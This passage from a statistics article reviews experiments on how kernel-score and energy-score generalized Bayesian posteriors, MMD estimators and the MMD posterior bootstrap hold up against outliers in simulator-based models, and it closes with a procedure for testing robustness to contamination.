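To compare the fits at n = 100, Pacchiardi and Dutta simulated new data from each posterior and scored the simulations against the observations:

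| Data and posterior | Energy score | Kernel score |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity, energy posterior | 36,912 | −8,053 |
| One quantity, kernel posterior | 41,541 | −8,088 |
| Five quantities, energy posterior | 227,662 | −8,867 |
| Five quantities, kernel posterior | 243,599 | −8,857 |

These totals are on a larger scale than a plain sum of 100 scores, so only comparisons between posteriors for the same data are meaningful. With one quantity, each posterior did best under its own score, as expected. With five quantities, the energy posterior did better under both scores, but its lead under the kernel score was only about 0.1%. The check used the same observations that produced the posteriors, so it measures fit rather than performance on new data.

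### A weather model with replaced series

The next test used a version of Lorenz96 with eight variables, 45 time steps and four unknown parameters. Pacchiardi and Dutta generated ten series from one set of parameter values, then replaced none, one or two of them with series generated from a different set of values. They reduced each series to six summary statistics, including the average variance and the covariance between neighbouring variables. The matching rule gave w = 41 for the kernel score under the convention used here.

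The experiment compared the posteriors with one from approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). The table gives the energy score of the statistics simulated from each posterior, measured against the uncontaminated series, and lower scores are better.

| Series replaced | Kernel posterior | Energy posterior | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 538 | 643 | 985 |
| 1 of 10 | 584 | 717 | 1,054 |
| 2 of 10 | 728 | 989 | 1,020 |

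The three methods rank in the same order by kernel score in every row. When two series were outliers, the kernel posterior's energy score was still 29% lower than ABC's, but the energy posterior had lost nearly all of its advantage over ABC. A second check, which compared the simulated and observed series at each time step, gave similar results. The kernel posterior beat ABC at most time steps at every level of contamination, while the energy posterior did so only with one outlier or none.

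This is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because the kernel posterior was already far ahead on clean data. ABC's score changed little when outliers were added, mainly because its posterior was so wide. The variances of its four parameters totaled 0.18, compared with 0.30 under the prior. The kernel posterior's total rose from 0.13 on clean data to 0.20 with two outliers, so it lost much of its gain in precision over the prior. The outliers also came from the same model, with parameter values inside the range of the prior, whereas a broken instrument could produce series that no parameter value explains.

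### A population model with a hand-set learning rate

The boom-and-bust model describes a population that grows until it exceeds a threshold and then collapses. If N is the current population and κ the threshold, the next value is

- Poisson with mean N(1 + r) if N ≤ κ
- binomial with N trials and survival probability α if N > κ

plus a small Poisson number of arrivals. Pacchiardi and Dutta again replaced up to two of ten series, each with 250 time steps, and reduced every series to 12 statistics. In the clean series, r was 0.4, κ was 50 and α was 0.09. In the outliers they were 0.9, 70 and 0.80.

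The matching rule failed in this experiment. For the kernel score, it gave a learning rate w of about 11,000 under the convention used here, which made the posterior too narrow to sample, so the researchers set w to 40 by hand. For the energy score, they lowered w from 4.7 to 2, but the chain still accepted only 1% of proposals with one outlier and fewer with two, so they dropped the energy score posterior from the analysis.

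| Series replaced | Energy score, kernel posterior | Energy score, ABC | Total variance, kernel posterior | Total variance, ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 115,537 | 257,156 | 0.87 | 95.0 |
| 1 of 10 | 92,216 | 174,541 | 0.98 | 59.7 |
| 2 of 10 | 143,102 | 268,772 | 2.60 | 92.2 |

The kernel posterior predicted the clean series much better than ABC did and remained far narrower than the ABC posterior. Its marginal distributions stayed near the true parameter values, but this result holds only for the learning rate the researchers chose. If the posterior is roughly normal, raising the learning rate w from 40 to 11,000 would make it about 17 times narrower. A shift that looks negligible at the lower rate could then leave the true value well outside the posterior interval.

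The summary statistics include means, variances, skewness and kurtosis, which can differ in size by orders of magnitude. Energy scores above 90,000 suggest that a few large statistics, probably the variances, account for most of the distances. The test may therefore show resistance to outliers mainly in those statistics.

The 2024 article by Pacchiardi and colleagues keeps the Cauchy experiment but omits the tests with outliers, so the outlier results come only from the 2022 preprint.

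### Estimators that minimise the MMD

Other groups have used larger samples. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier drew 200 observations from N(2, 1) and replaced between 0 and 20% of them with draws from a standard Cauchy distribution, which is centred at 0. They approximated the MMD-Bayes posterior with a normal distribution and used its mean as the estimate. Over 100 repetitions, this estimate's root-mean-square error was about the same as the median's, and lower when there were many outliers. Maximum likelihood did much worse. The results were similar when each observation had 15 quantities.

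Another experiment involved estimating the centre of a uniform distribution of width 1 from data contaminated with outliers from N(20, 1). Maximum likelihood takes the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations, so a single outlier moves the estimate from 1 to about 10. The sample mean's error grew in proportion to the share of outliers, while the MMD estimate hardly changed. These experiments test only the centre of the posterior, not whether its intervals have the right coverage.

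*Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) contaminated 30% of the data and also disturbed the process that determined which values were missing. The results depended heavily on how far the outliers were from the good data, which were centred at 0. The table gives the root-mean-square error for three estimators when the outliers were normally distributed.

| Centre of the outliers in every coordinate | MMD | Maximum likelihood | Median |
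|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 9.92 | 1.96 |

For outliers centred at 10, the MMD estimator's error was about one thirty-third of the maximum likelihood estimator's. For outliers centred at 1, it was only 13% smaller. When every outlier equalled 1 in all coordinates, the MMD error rose to 1.28. A tight cluster of outliers close to the good data is therefore harder for the MMD estimator to handle than a few extreme values.

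### A bootstrap without a learning rate

Dellaporta, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Simulator-based Models via the MMD Posterior Bootstrap*, avoided the choice of w altogether. In its simplest form, their method has three steps:

1. Give the n observations random positive weights that add up to 1.
2. Find the parameter value that minimises the weighted kernel score.
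3. Repeat with new weights, and treat the resulting parameter values as draws from the posterior.

Reweighting the data produces the spread of the draws, so there is no learning rate to set. This version uses no prior information, though the general method can add some through simulated extra observations.

The first test used 200 observations of four normally distributed quantities with a true mean of 1, but 10% of the observations came from a distribution with a mean of 20. The bootstrap with the kernel score gave estimates close to the true mean. The same bootstrap with the log-likelihood did not, because its draws are weighted averages of the data and should centre near 2.9. The bootstrap and ABC with the Wasserstein distance also did worse than the kernel-score bootstrap. The comparison between bootstraps is particularly useful because they differed only in the loss.

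For the g-and-k model, Dellaporta and colleagues used 2,048 observations and shifted a growing share of them by 50, half upward and half downward. Outliers on both sides barely affect the centre of the data but make the tails look heavier. The kernel-score bootstrap's estimates stayed much closer to the true values than those from Wasserstein ABC, particularly for skewness and tail weight.

Another experiment used 2,000 observations simulated from a model of two interacting genes with seven unknown parameters. Ten percent of the observations had Cauchy noise with a scale of 10 added to them. The posterior again concentrated around the true values. It took about two hours to compute, compared with more than eight for Wasserstein ABC.

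The theoretical guarantee is much looser than these results. With 200 observations and 10% contamination, it allows the expected MMD between the fitted model and the clean distribution to exceed the best possible value by 0.74. The MMD for a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed 1.41, so the bound rules out only very poor fits.

### When the whole data set is distorted

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses the MMD to adjust the summary statistics that a neural network uses to produce a posterior. One test used an epidemic model in which delayed weekend reporting distorted some of the observed case curves. The method outperformed the standard neural approach and a robust alternative, and its advantage grew as the share of distorted curves rose to 100%.

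Every curve was distorted, so the usual arguments about outliers, which rely on a clean majority, do not apply. The result shows that matching distributions can help with this kind of reporting error, but not that a kernel score could recover the true parameters from every faulty data set.

### Misleading posterior widths

A posterior can also look narrow because the sampler has barely moved. Pacchiardi and Dutta used clean data to study the effect of w on a model of a single-server queue. The exact posterior had a total variance of 0.21. The synthetic-likelihood posterior, which was a poor reference, had a total variance of 4.52, and setting w by the matching rule gave the energy posterior nearly the same total variance, 4.50.

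The researchers then raised w and reported much narrower posteriors. But the largest drop for the energy score, from 3.33 to 0.53, came when they raised w by only 6% and cut the sampler's step size from 0.04 to 0.01. In a roughly normal posterior, a 6% increase in w should reduce the variance by only about 6%, so the chain was probably taking steps too small to explore the posterior. The kernel score shows a similar drop when the step size changes.

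Such a chain could also make a posterior look robust, because it would stay near its starting point with or without outliers. A test of robustness therefore needs chains from several starting points, some far from the true parameters.

### A test for one's own model

The following procedure tests a model, score and sampler together:

1. Choose plausible parameter values and simulate a clean data set with as many observations as the real one. Apply the same summary statistics.
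2. Set the kernel, bandwidth and learning rate using clean simulations, then leave them unchanged.
3. Run the sampler from several starting points. Check that the chains agree, that the posterior covers the true values, and that it is clearly narrower than the prior. Record the mean and standard deviation of each parameter that matters.
4. Replace one observation, then 5%, 10% and 20% of them, with outliers. Place these at about 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 times the spread of the clean data. Try outliers on one side, on both sides and in a tight cluster, as well as any fault that the instruments are known to produce. Add them to the raw data before computing summary statistics.
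5. Refit the model to each contaminated data set, keeping the remaining clean observations the same. Divide the change in the posterior mean by the standard deviation from the clean fit.
6. Repeat everything with new clean data sets, because one data set may be unusually favourable.

The ratio in step 5 shows how much coverage the intervals would lose. Suppose the posterior is normal and its 95% intervals have the right coverage on clean data. If outliers shift the posterior without changing its width, coverage falls to 92% for a shift of half a standard deviation, 83% for one, and 48% for two. Because the posterior narrows as data accumulate, the test should use the real sample size.

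Step 4 needs several distances because a test with only extreme outliers would miss the kernel posterior's sensitivity to nearby ones.

If the likely share of outliers is unknown, it may be possible to estimate it roughly from the data. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) infers the share together with the model. For each posterior draw, the inferred share determines how many observations to flag, and the fitted model determines which ones. The flagged observations can suggest realistic outliers for the test, though outliers close to the good data will be hard to identify.

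With four levels of contamination, five distances and 20 data sets, the procedure requires 420 posteriors for each type of outlier, including the clean fits, which may be too many for a slow simulator. An amortised method trains a neural network once and then produces posteriors for new data sets with little extra computation. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* combines this approach with a proof of robustness to outliers. Its method replaces the kernel score with a weighted score-matching loss, which uses gradients of the log density, and one version needs no MCMC. For a kernel-score posterior, a user with limited computing time can start with the distances and faults that seem most likely, including at least one cluster close to the good data.
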